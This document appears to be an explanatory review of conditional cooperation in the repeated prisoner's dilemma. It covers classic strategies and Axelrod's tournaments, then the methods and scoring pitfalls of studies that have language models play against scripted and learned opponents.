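# Conditional cooperation by language models in repeated games against scripted and learned opponents

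## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the strategies that answer the other player

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two cooperators each earn more than two defectors. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same pair plays many rounds, so each player can base its next move on what the other has done, which is called conditional cooperation. Biologists, economists and political scientists have studied it since the 1950s in people, animals and computer programs written to play the game.

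More recently, researchers have had large language models play the game. Many models cooperate with an opponent that cooperates and defect against one that has just defected. The reason is not yet known. A model may have a strategy, it may follow cues in the prompt, or its training may have rewarded reciprocity against opponents that adapted to it. Researchers studying this question take their payoffs, opponents and standards of comparison from the older theory of the game.

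### One round

Four payoffs, each denoted by a letter, define the game. Nearly everyone uses the same numbers for them, which Press and Dyson (2012) call the conventional values in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

| Points for the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
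| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

An outcome is a pair of letters with the player's own move first, so CD means "I cooperated, the other defected".

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better in both cases, so a player who cares only about points does not need to predict the opponent's choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 1 point, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

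The repeated game usually has one more condition, 2R > T + S, which these payoffs satisfy (6 > 5). Under this condition, players earn more from steady mutual cooperation than from taking turns exploiting each other, which would earn each player 2.5 points a round here.

### Why repetition changes the answer

In the 1950s, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds, and the players did not settle on defection. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) recounts John Nash's objection that the experimenters had tested a repeated game, which has other solutions. In a repeated game, defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds.

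The size of this loss depends on how likely the game is to continue. Let w be the stopping probability, the chance that the game ends after any given round, and let δ = 1 − w be the continuation probability. The game then lasts 1/w rounds on average, which is 100 rounds for w = 0.01 and two for w = 0.5. A point available one round from now is worth δ points now, a point two rounds from now is worth δ², and so on.

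Take an opponent that plays grim trigger: it cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good. Cooperating with it forever earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting earns 5 once. After that the opponent never cooperates again, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 point a round. The total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

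The general formula for the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the expected payoffs ahead are the same in every round.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It punishes defection less than grim trigger does, so it needs a higher continuation probability, δ, to sustain cooperation. An opponent can defect once and collect 5, then cooperate and collect 0 while tit-for-tat defects in return, after which both players cooperate again. Those two rounds are worth 5 + 0δ, while two rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 3δ. Cooperation holds only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3. Tit-for-tat must also withstand an opponent that defects forever, but this requires only δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, then, grim trigger can sustain cooperation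 and tit-for-tat can't.

Cooperation becomes possible in equilibrium once δ crosses a threshold, but it isn't guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every value of δ. The folk theorem, a general result on repeated games, states that if the future matters enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium provided each player gets at least P. So an experimenter can't predict from theory alone what a sensible player will do in round one.

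### When the last round is known

All of this assumes that neither player knows which round is the last. Suppose instead that both know the game has exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no later round to influence, so the single-round argument applies and both defect. Since both will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, the same argument applies to round nine, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves mutual defection in every round as the only equilibrium. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen note in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that this holds for any known finite number of rounds.

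The backward induction argument for defecting is stronger for the last round than for earlier ones. In round ten, defecting earns more than cooperating against any opponent. In round nine, defecting is better only if the player expects the opponent to defect in round ten regardless, and each earlier round requires a longer chain of such expectations. Against a tit-for-tat player, the best plan for ten known rounds is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout, as backward induction recommends, earns 5 + 9 = 14. A player that defects only at the end may therefore be reasoning quite well about its opponent, and people in experiments do sometimes cooperate in games of known length.

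### Strategies as five numbers

A full strategy would give a move for every possible history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Much of the theory therefore focuses on memory-1 strategies, which depend only on the last round. Five probabilities fully describe such a strategy: the chance of cooperating in round one, and the chance of cooperating after each of CC, CD, DC and DD. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) lists the best-known ones in this form. The last two columns below follow from these probabilities and give each strategy's first five moves against two simple opponents.

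| Strategy | Round one; CC, CD, DC, DD | Against constant defection | Against a defection in round one only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 | C C C C C | C C C C C |
| Always defect | 0; 0, 0, 0, 0 | D D D D D | D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | 1; 1, 0, 1, 0 | C D D D D | C D C C C |
| Grim trigger | 1; 1, 0, 0, 0 | C D D D D | C D D D D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1; 1, 0, 0, 1 | C D C D C | C D D D D |
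| Forgiver | 1; 1, 0, 1, 1 | C D C D C | C D C C C |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches otherwise. Forgiver cooperates in every round except the one right after it is exploited.

The bottom four strategies have the same first three numbers, so they all open with cooperation, cooperate after CC and defect after CD. They differ only after DC and DD, the rounds in which the player itself defected. Against an opponent that always cooperates, they can't be told apart from each other or from always cooperate, however long the game. An opponent that always defects separates tit-for-tat and grim trigger from the other two. An opponent that defects once and then cooperates separates tit-for-tat and Forgiver from the other two. Identifying the strategy takes both of these opponents, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that a player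 "uses tit-for-tat" based on only one kind of opponent.

The same two numbers determine what happens after a mistake. If one player in a pair of tit-for-tat players or a pair of Forgivers defects by accident, the two then take turns defecting (CD, DC, CD), and each averages 2.5 points per round. Two grim triggers defect forever. Two players of win-stay, lose-shift both defect for one round and then return to cooperation, which is the strategy's main attraction in noisy games. Generous tit-for-tat, (1; 1, q, 1, q), instead repairs errors by cooperating with some probability q after the other player has defected.

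### Partners, extortioners and generous players

Some of these strategies are safe to adopt, and others can be exploited. A partner strategy cooperates fully with its own copy, and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. As Murase and Baek (2020) put it in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, a player facing a partner strategy can do no better than to play it too. Always cooperate is not a partner strategy because a defector earns 5 points a round against it, more than a copy would. Always defect is not one either, because two copies don't cooperate. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that partner strategies exist for every repeated prisoner's dilemma and every memory length.

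With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger and tit-for-tat become partners once δ passes 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift both alternate between C and D against a constant defector, who therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so defecting and cooperating tie in an endless game. If the game has any chance of ending, the defector does better because the 5 comes before the 1. The conditions in Hilbe and colleagues give the same result, and Pal and colleagues observe that Forgiver stops being a Nash equilibrium as soon as w is above zero.

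The size of that failure matters, though, and a yes-or-no test of whether a strategy is an equilibrium doesn't measure it. At w = 0.01 the defector gets about 3.01 points a round, compared with 3 for a cooperator. At w = 0.5 the defector gets about 3.67. The definitions also differ slightly. Hilbe and colleagues also require that an opponent who earns R leave the partner with R, and the constant defector in the endless game leaves win-stay, lose-shift with an average of only 0.5.

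Generosity must be limited for the same reason. According to Hilbe and colleagues' formula for infinitely repeated games, generous tit-for-tat remains a partner strategy with these payoffs only if it forgives fewer than one defection in three. Under their conditions for finite games, the limit falls to about one in four when the continuation probability is 0.9.

The opposite of a partner is a rival, a strategy that never earns less than its opponent. Always defect is a rival, and Press and Dyson found a subtler kind, the extortionate strategy, which keeps its own long-run surplus over P at a chosen multiple of the opponent's surplus. For a multiple of three, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. The opponent can always raise its own score by cooperating more, but the extortioner then gains three times as much. If the opponent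 cooperates every time, the extortioner averages about 3.73 points and the opponent about 1.91. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with a multiple of one.

Extortion works on an opponent that adjusts its play step by step towards a higher score without modelling the other player's strategy. An opponent that understands the scheme can refuse, which lowers both scores, and hold out for better terms. Press and Dyson compare that situation to an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Extortioners also do badly against each other, because they never cooperate after DD and so two copies end up with 1 point each.

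A generous strategy fixes a similar relation between the two players' scores, but one that favours the opponent. When the players don't fully cooperate, the generous player bears more of the loss. The opponent can again raise their own score most easily by cooperating, which this time moves both players towards 3 points each. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, found that generous strategies succeed in evolving populations. In an experiment that Hilbe and colleagues review, people played against either an extortionate or a generous computer program without being told what they were playing against. The extortionate program outscored every person it played, but the generous program earned more on average because people cooperated with it.

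### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had tested strategies for the repeated game in two computer tournaments long before these results. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, for which he invited mainly game theorists to submit programs. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. Tit-for-tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won and was the shortest program in the field.

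Axelrod published the result and invited entries for a second tournament. 63 strategies took part, and the players did not know how long a game would last. He drew five game lengths in advance, from 63 to 308 rounds, using a stopping probability of 0.00346, and applied the same five to every pair. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is easy to understand. Because tit-for-tat defects only after its opponent has, it can at best tie in any one game, but it won the tournament by scoring well against nearly every opponent.

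Tit-for-tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on chance and on which strategies were entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the entries' original Fortran code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, with an average score of 2.878 points a round. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate version, which added rules for escaping mutual defection and cycles of retaliation, won 31%, with an average of 2.861. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which remains hard to beat while those entries form the majority. Tit-for-tat's win in the first tournament also depended on the entries, since tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won if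 anyone had submitted it.

No strategy can be best against every field, because the best opening move depends on the opponent. It is D against always defect, but C against grim trigger if the game is long enough, since grim trigger never cooperates again after a single defection. For a player who doesn't yet know which of the two it faces, the better opening move depends on how common each one is.

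The same holds in larger trials. In *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2020) ran 195 strategies through 45,686 tournaments, and the top ranks changed with the type of tournament. Complex strategies trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting a program towards whatever has scored well) did best in standard tournaments, but no strategy won reliably in noisy ones. Defecting strategies won once the stopping probability exceeded about 0.1, although grim trigger can sustain cooperation with its own copy up to a stopping probability of 0.5. A strategy can therefore be stable among its own copies and still score poorly against a mix of others. A model's rank in a tournament likewise depends partly on the other entrants.

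### A language model as a player

Axelrod's entrants were programs with written rules that anyone could read, but a language model has no such rule to read. It plays a game through a series of exchanges in which it receives text and returns text.

Pal and colleagues used short, typical prompts. Each prompt explains that the model is interacting with another agent over several rounds, that each side picks L or R without knowing the other's choice, how many points each of the four combinations brings, and that the final reward is the total number of points. It then lists each agent's choice and points from the previous round, and ends with instructions to answer with only the character L or R. Pal and colleagues left out the words "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" to avoid hinting at an answer.

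In this kind of set-up the model retains nothing between requests, so its only record of the game is what the researcher writes into the prompt. Pal and colleagues listed every earlier round in the prompts for their ten-round games. In their main experiment they described only the previous round, which could be hypothetical. They asked for a move 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes and 50 times for the opening round. The share of cooperative answers in each of these five situations gives the five numbers of a memory-1 strategy. Extending the record to two rounds raises the number of situations to 21.

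This shortcut, which has no equivalent for human players, lets researchers calculate how a model would fare against opponents it has never played. But Pal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero for four of their five models. At that setting a model tends to repeat itself, so 50 identical answers from it are much weaker evidence than the same answer from 50 people. A model's reply to a single described round may also differ from its reply to the same round at the end of a long record. When the prompt includes the whole history, the frequency of cooperation after CD is an average over many different histories, and Pal and colleagues caution that such a frequency summarises behaviour but is not the strategy itself.

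For a language model, the points are only numbers in the text. A person in a laboratory usually takes home money, and a program in an evolutionary simulation leaves more copies if it scores well. Querying a model does not change it, whether it earns 14 points or 32, so anything it does to earn more comes from its earlier training and the prompt.

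## How tournaments between paired agents are run and scored

To test how a language model plays, a researcher writes the prompt, chooses the opponents and the number of matches, and decides how to treat replies that contain no valid move. Studies differ on nearly all of these choices. Some of the choices change which moves earn the most points, and others change how often the model's opponents cooperate or defect. Cooperation rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare without checking how each was obtained.

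### What the model reads

Most prompts contain the rules, a record of the earlier rounds and a request for the next move. This layout comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), an early set of experiments with ten-round games. Affonso (2026) used it with 25 models from seven developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

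The rules usually state a goal, which can change the game. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), the goal is to collect as many points as possible in the long run. In *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of whether models' skills carry over between languages, the player with the higher total after ten rounds wins. If only winning matters, this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave the gap between the players unchanged, while defecting on a cooperator moves it 5 points in the defector's favor. A player that defects in every round can't lose, so defection under these rules reveals little about how a model would treat a partner when the goal is to maximize its own points.

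Other prompts contain hints. The one in *The Memory Curse* (2026) adds that the other player will see each move and may respond to it later, which nearly explains why reciprocity is advantageous. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the model plays as a human with a limited ability to work out optimal strategies. Measuring how much such phrases matter requires experiments that change only the wording. The second study also uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of the usual 5, so both grim trigger and tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation from a continuation probability of 1/3, instead of 1/2 and 2/3 respectively.

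Like Pal and colleagues, many researchers avoid the usual names for the moves. *Modeling Human Behavior* uses the colours blue and yellow, and Affonso used pairs of letters such as J and F. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, called the moves "action_a" and "action_b". Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, instead named the game and asked for "cooperate" or "defect". They tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one with the most consistent results.

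Neutral names don't remove every bias, because a model may tend to choose whichever option is listed first. In Tonini and Galke's rules, action_a always meant cooperation and came first, so this tendency would look like cooperation. Affonso drew a pair of letters for each match and shuffled the order of the two options in each round, which should average out the tendency. In an example in Affonso's supplement, the letter for cooperation changes from one round to the next. If that happened within a match, the record of earlier rounds would be very hard to use, and models would look less responsive to their opponents than they are.

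The record can be one running text, as in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, or a series of chat messages, as in Singh and colleagues' tournament. Tonini and Galke wrote out both moves and both scores for every round. Records also differ in how far back they go. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between models and classic strategies and showed at most 20 past moves. A short record rules out some strategies, such as tit-for-two-tats, which a player who sees only one past round can't follow because it depends on whether the opponent defected twice in a row.

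*Nicer Than Humans* set the length of the record by having a model play an opponent that always defects and picking the length at which the model responded best. The test assumed that a well-informed player would defect too. That assumption is reasonable for this opponent, but the choice may favour a length at which the model gives up on cooperation quickly.

Researchers also decide what to tell the models about when the game will end. Affonso's prompts give the current round and the total, as in "round 1 of 10", so defection in the last round may lower the cooperation rates somewhat. Singh and colleagues ran some games with a known length of 50 rounds and others with a 5% chance of stopping after each round, which last 20 rounds on average. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* gives a 99% chance of another round, or 100 rounds on average. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models that each round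 had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last, depending on the tournament. They also ended every match by round 30, which about one match in 21 reaches when the stopping chance is 10%.

### Opponents and pairings

A scripted opponent follows a rule that someone wrote in advance, so the researcher knows what strategy the model faced. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses four scripts: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and random moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros used ten, Affonso 13, and Singh and colleagues 240. Many researchers take their scripts from the Axelrod library, a collection of Python programs introduced in *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). Researchers sometimes keep the roster small so they can study a model more closely. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*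 (2026) mainly pairs one open-weight model with five scripts, because most of its experiments need access to the model's internal states.

Affonso argues that scripted opponents behave identically against every model, which is true of scripts that ignore the other player, such as always defect. Tit-for-tat applies the same rule to every model, but the rule is to copy the model's moves, so it cooperates with models that cooperate and defects against those that defect.

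The roster can also include learned opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports a tournament in which computer-trained strategies took the top ranks. The best of them never defected first but retaliated quickly against opponents that did. A language model can also play another model or a copy of itself. In that case, neither player's rule is known, so a low cooperation rate could be due to either one.

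In a round-robin, every entrant plays every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 matches for n entrants. Payne and Alloui-Cros had 24 entrants, so each phase of a tournament took 276 matches. Affonso tested 25 models. Sixteen of them, most of them cheap to run, played each other, copies of themselves and the scripted strategies. The other nine, which cost 10 to 30 times as much per match, played only the scripted strategies.

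Some designs restrict who meets whom. On a network, each player meets only its neighbours, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* reviews the theory of such games. *Modeling Human Behavior* compares a fixed partner with a partner that changes between rounds. When the partner changes, the model has no record of its current opponent's earlier moves, so it can't reciprocate them.

### Repeats, randomness and unusable replies

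A model's output is partly random, so a single match is weak evidence. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* has 30 runs per condition, and Singh and colleagues played each pairing 20 times. Affonso played each match five times with the cheaper models and once with the expensive ones, but the paper's totals are inconsistent, with 54,560 matches for the cheaper models alone and 51,906 for all 25 models. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their four main tournaments once, so their results don't show how much the outcome of the same tournament could vary.

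Repeating a match adds little when the temperature is 0, as in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. Affonso set it to 1.0, which shows how much a model's behaviour varies but may also produce chance defections, and a single defection ends cooperation with grim trigger. Payne and Alloui-Cros used 0.7 for Claude and the newer OpenAI model but left Gemini at its default, so some of the differences they found between companies' models could come from temperature.

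Researchers need a rule for replies that contain no valid move. Affonso discarded the match and reports failure rates below 1%, which could be per match or per reply. A ten-round match between two models takes 20 replies, so a 1% failure rate per reply would remove about 18% of such matches. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reproduces a prompt that makes cooperation the default move. Under that rule, a model that tried to defect in every round but garbled one reply in ten would appear to cooperate 10% of the time.

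Some studies also check whether the model understood the game. The questions in *Nicer Than Humans* include which move a player made in a given round. Tonini and Galke asked the models similar questions after every match, as well as whether the opponent played tit-for-tat and whether it was forgiving. If a model can't identify what its opponent did, its cooperation is unlikely to be a considered response to the opponent. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the model was responding to its opponent, since it might report the last move correctly and still ignore it when choosing its own.

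### Three ways to obtain a model's moves

Live play, in which the model chooses one move per round, is closest to how people play in a laboratory. The model can respond to a long history, and the opponent can respond to the model. But earlier moves determine which situations arise, so a match between two models that cooperate throughout doesn't show how either would react to defection.

Pal and colleagues close this gap by asking the model for a move after every possible outcome of the previous round, so each outcome gets the same number of answers however rare it would be in play. But some answers then concern situations the model might never bring about, such as having just defected against a cooperator.

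The model can also write a complete strategy before the match. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), a model describes a strategy in words, which is then turned into a Python program that plays matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches each player's move has a 10% chance of flipping, so only 81% of rounds go as both programs intended. The tournament takes little compute because the model makes no decisions during play, and anyone can read the program afterwards. But writing a strategy is a different task from playing, because a model can write down tit-for-tat from having read about it and still choose differently when it plays one round at a time.

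In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for ten-round games in which each program could read its opponent's code. The models could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous version. This setup lets a program choose to cooperate only with programs whose code looks cooperative, which is not possible in live play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs from the Axelrod library would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, predicted correctly for 88% of the programs when their names and comments were hidden.

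### The scores

The cooperation rate is the share of all of a player's moves that are C. First-round cooperation is the share of matches that the player opens with C, before it has seen any move from the current opponent. The remaining scores describe responses:

- Retaliation is the share of the opponent's defections that the player follows with D in the next round.
- Forgiveness is the share of the opponent's defections that the player follows with C in the next round.
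- P(C | opponent cooperated) is the share of the opponent's cooperative moves that the player follows with C in the next round.
- The four-outcome vector is a memory-1 strategy without its opening move: the chances of C after CC, CD, DC and DD.

The opponent's move in the last round doesn't count towards any of these measures, because the agent has no later round in which to respond. Retaliation and forgiveness always add up to 1, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting one.

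P(C | opponent cooperated) combines two situations, because the opponent cooperated in both CC and DC. If n is the number of times an outcome occurred and p is the player's chance of cooperating after it, then

P(C | opponent cooperated) = (n(CC) × p(CC) + n(DC) × p(DC)) / (n(CC) + n(DC)).

Grim trigger has p(CC) = 1 and p(DC) = 0, so a score that combines these two cases can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how often each occurred in the match. The forgiveness score combines CD and DD in the same way. The four-outcome vector is the most informative of these scores because it reports each case separately, but it doesn't capture responses to rounds before the previous one.

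Tournaments also rank players by points or by wins, and the two rankings can conflict. Singh and colleagues count wins, so tit-for-tat ranks low however many points it earns, because it can at best tie a match. Neither points nor cooperation rates show a player's intentions. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that a player may cooperate for several rounds to exploit the other's trust at a critical moment, and that its cooperation rate would still look cooperative. They therefore also score the reasons and messages that the models write.

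Affonso's main cooperation rates pool ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. One version raises the temptation payoff (T) to 7, which breaks the condition 2R > T + S. In that game, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 points they would earn from steady cooperation, even though their cooperation rate is only 50%.

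### A script with a single defection

Suppose a scripted opponent defects in round 4 of a ten-round game and cooperates in every other round, whatever the other player does. Here are the moves that seven rules produce against it, with the usual payoffs.

| Rule | Moves | Points | Forgiveness | C after opponent's C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate; tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C C C C C | 27 | 1/1 | 8/8 |
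| Tit-for-tat; Forgiver | C C C C D C C C C C | 29 | 0/1 | 8/8 |
| Grim trigger; win-stay, lose-shift | C C C C D D D D D D | 39 | 0/1 | 3/8 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D D D D D | 46 | 0/1 | 0/8 |

Tit-for-tat earns 3 points in each of the first three rounds, 0 in round 4, 5 in round 5 and 3 in each of the last five, for a total of 29. Grim trigger earns the same through round 4 and then 5 points in each of the last six rounds, for a total of 39.

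Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a forgiveness of zero because both defect in the round right after a defection, so a score of zero doesn't identify grim trigger. The two rules differ once the opponent cooperates again. The opponent cooperates eight times before the final round, and tit-for-tat follows all eight with C, while grim trigger follows only the three that came before the defection.

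Affonso calls a model a grudge-holder if it cooperates after more than 60% of the opponent's cooperative moves and after fewer than 3% of the opponent's defections. He regards this pattern as consistent with grim trigger. A perfect tit-for-tat player would also meet this definition, because it cooperates after 100% of the opponent's cooperative moves and 0% of the opponent's defections.

The points in the table are also misleading because the script always cooperates after round 4, whatever the other player does. Each further defection therefore earns 5 points instead of 3 without lowering later scores. Always defect gets the highest score, and grim trigger beats tit-for-tat by 10 points because it exploits the script's unconditional cooperation.

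The ranking reverses if the opponent responds to the agent's moves. The last column below gives the points against a tit-for-tat player that defects by mistake in round 4. The middle columns show a script that defects in rounds 4 and 5 and otherwise cooperates.

| Rule | Moves against two defections | Points against two defections | Points against tit-for-tat with one mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
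| Always cooperate | C C C C C C C C C C | 24 | 27 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C D C C C C | 26 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C D D C C C C | 27 | 24 |
| Forgiver | C C C C D C C C C C | 25 | 24 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C C C D C C C C C | 25 | 21 |
| Grim trigger | C C C C D D D D D D | 35 | 19 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D D D D D | 42 | 14 |

In a game against tit-for-tat with one mistake, grim trigger ends with 19 points because both players end up defecting for the rest of the game. Always cooperate earns 27 because it keeps cooperating after the mistake.

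A script with two defections in a row also distinguishes rules that a single defection can't. Tit-for-two-tats now retaliates, unlike always cooperate. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation in round 6 because it switches after mutual defection, while grim trigger keeps defecting. Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift make identical moves here but differ against the script with one defection. Together, the two scripts distinguish all seven rules if the player follows its rule without error.

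### How the roster changes a cooperation rate

A player's cooperation rate can vary greatly with its opponents, even if its strategy stays the same. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates 100% of the time with an opponent that always cooperates and 10% of the time with one that always defects. Its overall rate is 91% if nine out of ten opponents always cooperate and the other always defects, and 19% if those proportions are reversed.

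Strategies written by models also cooperate less with aggressive opponents. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) scores cooperation from 0 to 1. Strategies that Claude 4.6 wrote under instructions to be cooperative scored 0.991 against other cooperative strategies and 0.298 against aggressive ones.

The same problem affects comparisons between Affonso's models, since the expensive ones played only against scripts, while the others also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 has a cooperation rate of 71.5%, compared with 39.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with capability. But Opus's opponents cooperated in about 72% of the rounds Affonso used to measure reciprocity, while Haiku's opponents cooperated in 50%.

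Haiku cooperated after 68.5% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 5.1% of their defections, or about 37% of the time overall, excluding first rounds. If its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, the same two percentages would give 51%, removing about 14 points of the roughly 32-point gap between the models. This estimate is rough because tit-for-tat and similar opponents cooperate more with a player that cooperates, so Opus probably caused some of the cooperation it met.

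This objection applies less to Affonso's lowest rate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its moves, and in only 2.1% of those that followed an opponent's cooperation. Friendlier opponents would hardly have raised its rate unless its responses had also changed.

### A tournament with teams

Tonini and Galke, at the University of Southern Denmark, varied the pairing structure itself. They wanted to test a theory of human cooperation, according to which repeated contact and competition between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. Each tournament had six players, all running on the same model, under one of three conditions:

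- Repeated interaction: the players had no teams, and all 15 pairs met.
- Group competition: the players formed two teams of three, and only the nine pairs from different teams met.
- Combined: the players formed two teams of three, and all 15 pairs met.

Each match ran for several rounds, but either player could end it early. Every five rounds the model drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it. Tonini and Galke ran each condition five times with each of three small open-weight models. The table gives the overall cooperation rate, with the first-round rate in brackets.

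| Model | Repeated interaction | Group competition | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14b | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.26) | 0.32 (0.39) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 0.21 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.29) | 0.43 (0.43) |
| Cogito 14b | 0.50 (0.61) | 0.59 (0.71) | 0.55 (0.65) |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the theory predicts. Cogito cooperated most under group competition and did worst on the questions about the game. Tonini and Galke suspect its cooperation reflects a built-in bias or superficial pattern matching more than strategy.

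The stated goal changed along with the pairing, so the pairing can't explain the whole result. In the prompt, the goal was the highest personal score under repeated interaction, the highest group score under group competition, and both in the combined condition. Repeated interaction and the combined condition have the same 15 pairs, so Phi4's rise from 0.21 to 0.43 between them must come from the teams and the new goal, or from chance.

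The group goal also changes the incentives within a team. With the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates add 6 points to their team's total if both cooperate, 5 if one defects, and 2 if both defect. Cooperating with a teammate raises the group score whatever the teammate does, so a player that maximizes only that score faces no dilemma. Tonini and Galke found that the higher rates in the combined condition came mainly from matches between teammates, which fits this simpler explanation. An experiment that changed the pairs and kept the goal fixed could separate the effect of the pairing from that of the goal.

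First-round cooperation is a better test in one respect, because the prompt hid a new opponent's identity and team. It still rose in the combined condition for Qwen3 and Phi4. But two of each player's five opponents were teammates, so a player following the group goal had some reason to open with C. The 95% intervals also overlap. For Phi4, they run from 0.22 to 0.37 under repeated interaction and from 0.35 to 0.51 in the combined condition. Tonini and Galke call this measure one-shot cooperation, but more rounds could follow, so a player may also have opened with C to try to start a cooperative match.

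### From scores to the next generation

In an evolutionary tournament, a strategy's score in each round-robin determines its share of the next generation, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes. Axelrod ran one after his tournaments of submitted programs. Strategies that exploit weak opponents can do well at first and then decline as those opponents disappear.

Payne and Alloui-Cros applied this to language models. Their main tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models, which makes 24 players, and lasted five phases. After each phase they calculated the next population as follows:

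1. Divide each strategy's total points by its number of moves to get its fitness, F.
2. Average the fitness of all strategies still present, counting each strategy once however many copies it has.
3. Multiply each strategy's number of copies by (F / average)².
4. Round to whole numbers. A strategy whose result is below 0.5 dies out.
5. If the total isn't 24, remove copies of the least fit strategy or add copies of the fittest.

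For example, suppose three strategies have eight copies each and fitnesses of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6. The average fitness is 2.0, so the squared ratios of fitness to average are 1.44, 1 and 0.64. Multiplying these by eight gives 11.52, 8 and 5.12 copies, which round to 12, 8 and 5. That is one more than the original total of 24, so the weakest strategy loses a copy and the next phase starts with 12, 8 and 4. Without squaring, it would start with 10, 8 and 6.

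Rounding makes the process coarse when a strategy has only two copies. Before the final adjustment, such a strategy gains a copy only if its fitness is at least about 12% above average, and it dies out at once only if its fitness is below half the average. Surviving five phases is therefore fairly easy. In one additional tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros reintroduced a player that moves at random in every phase to keep the population from stabilizing.

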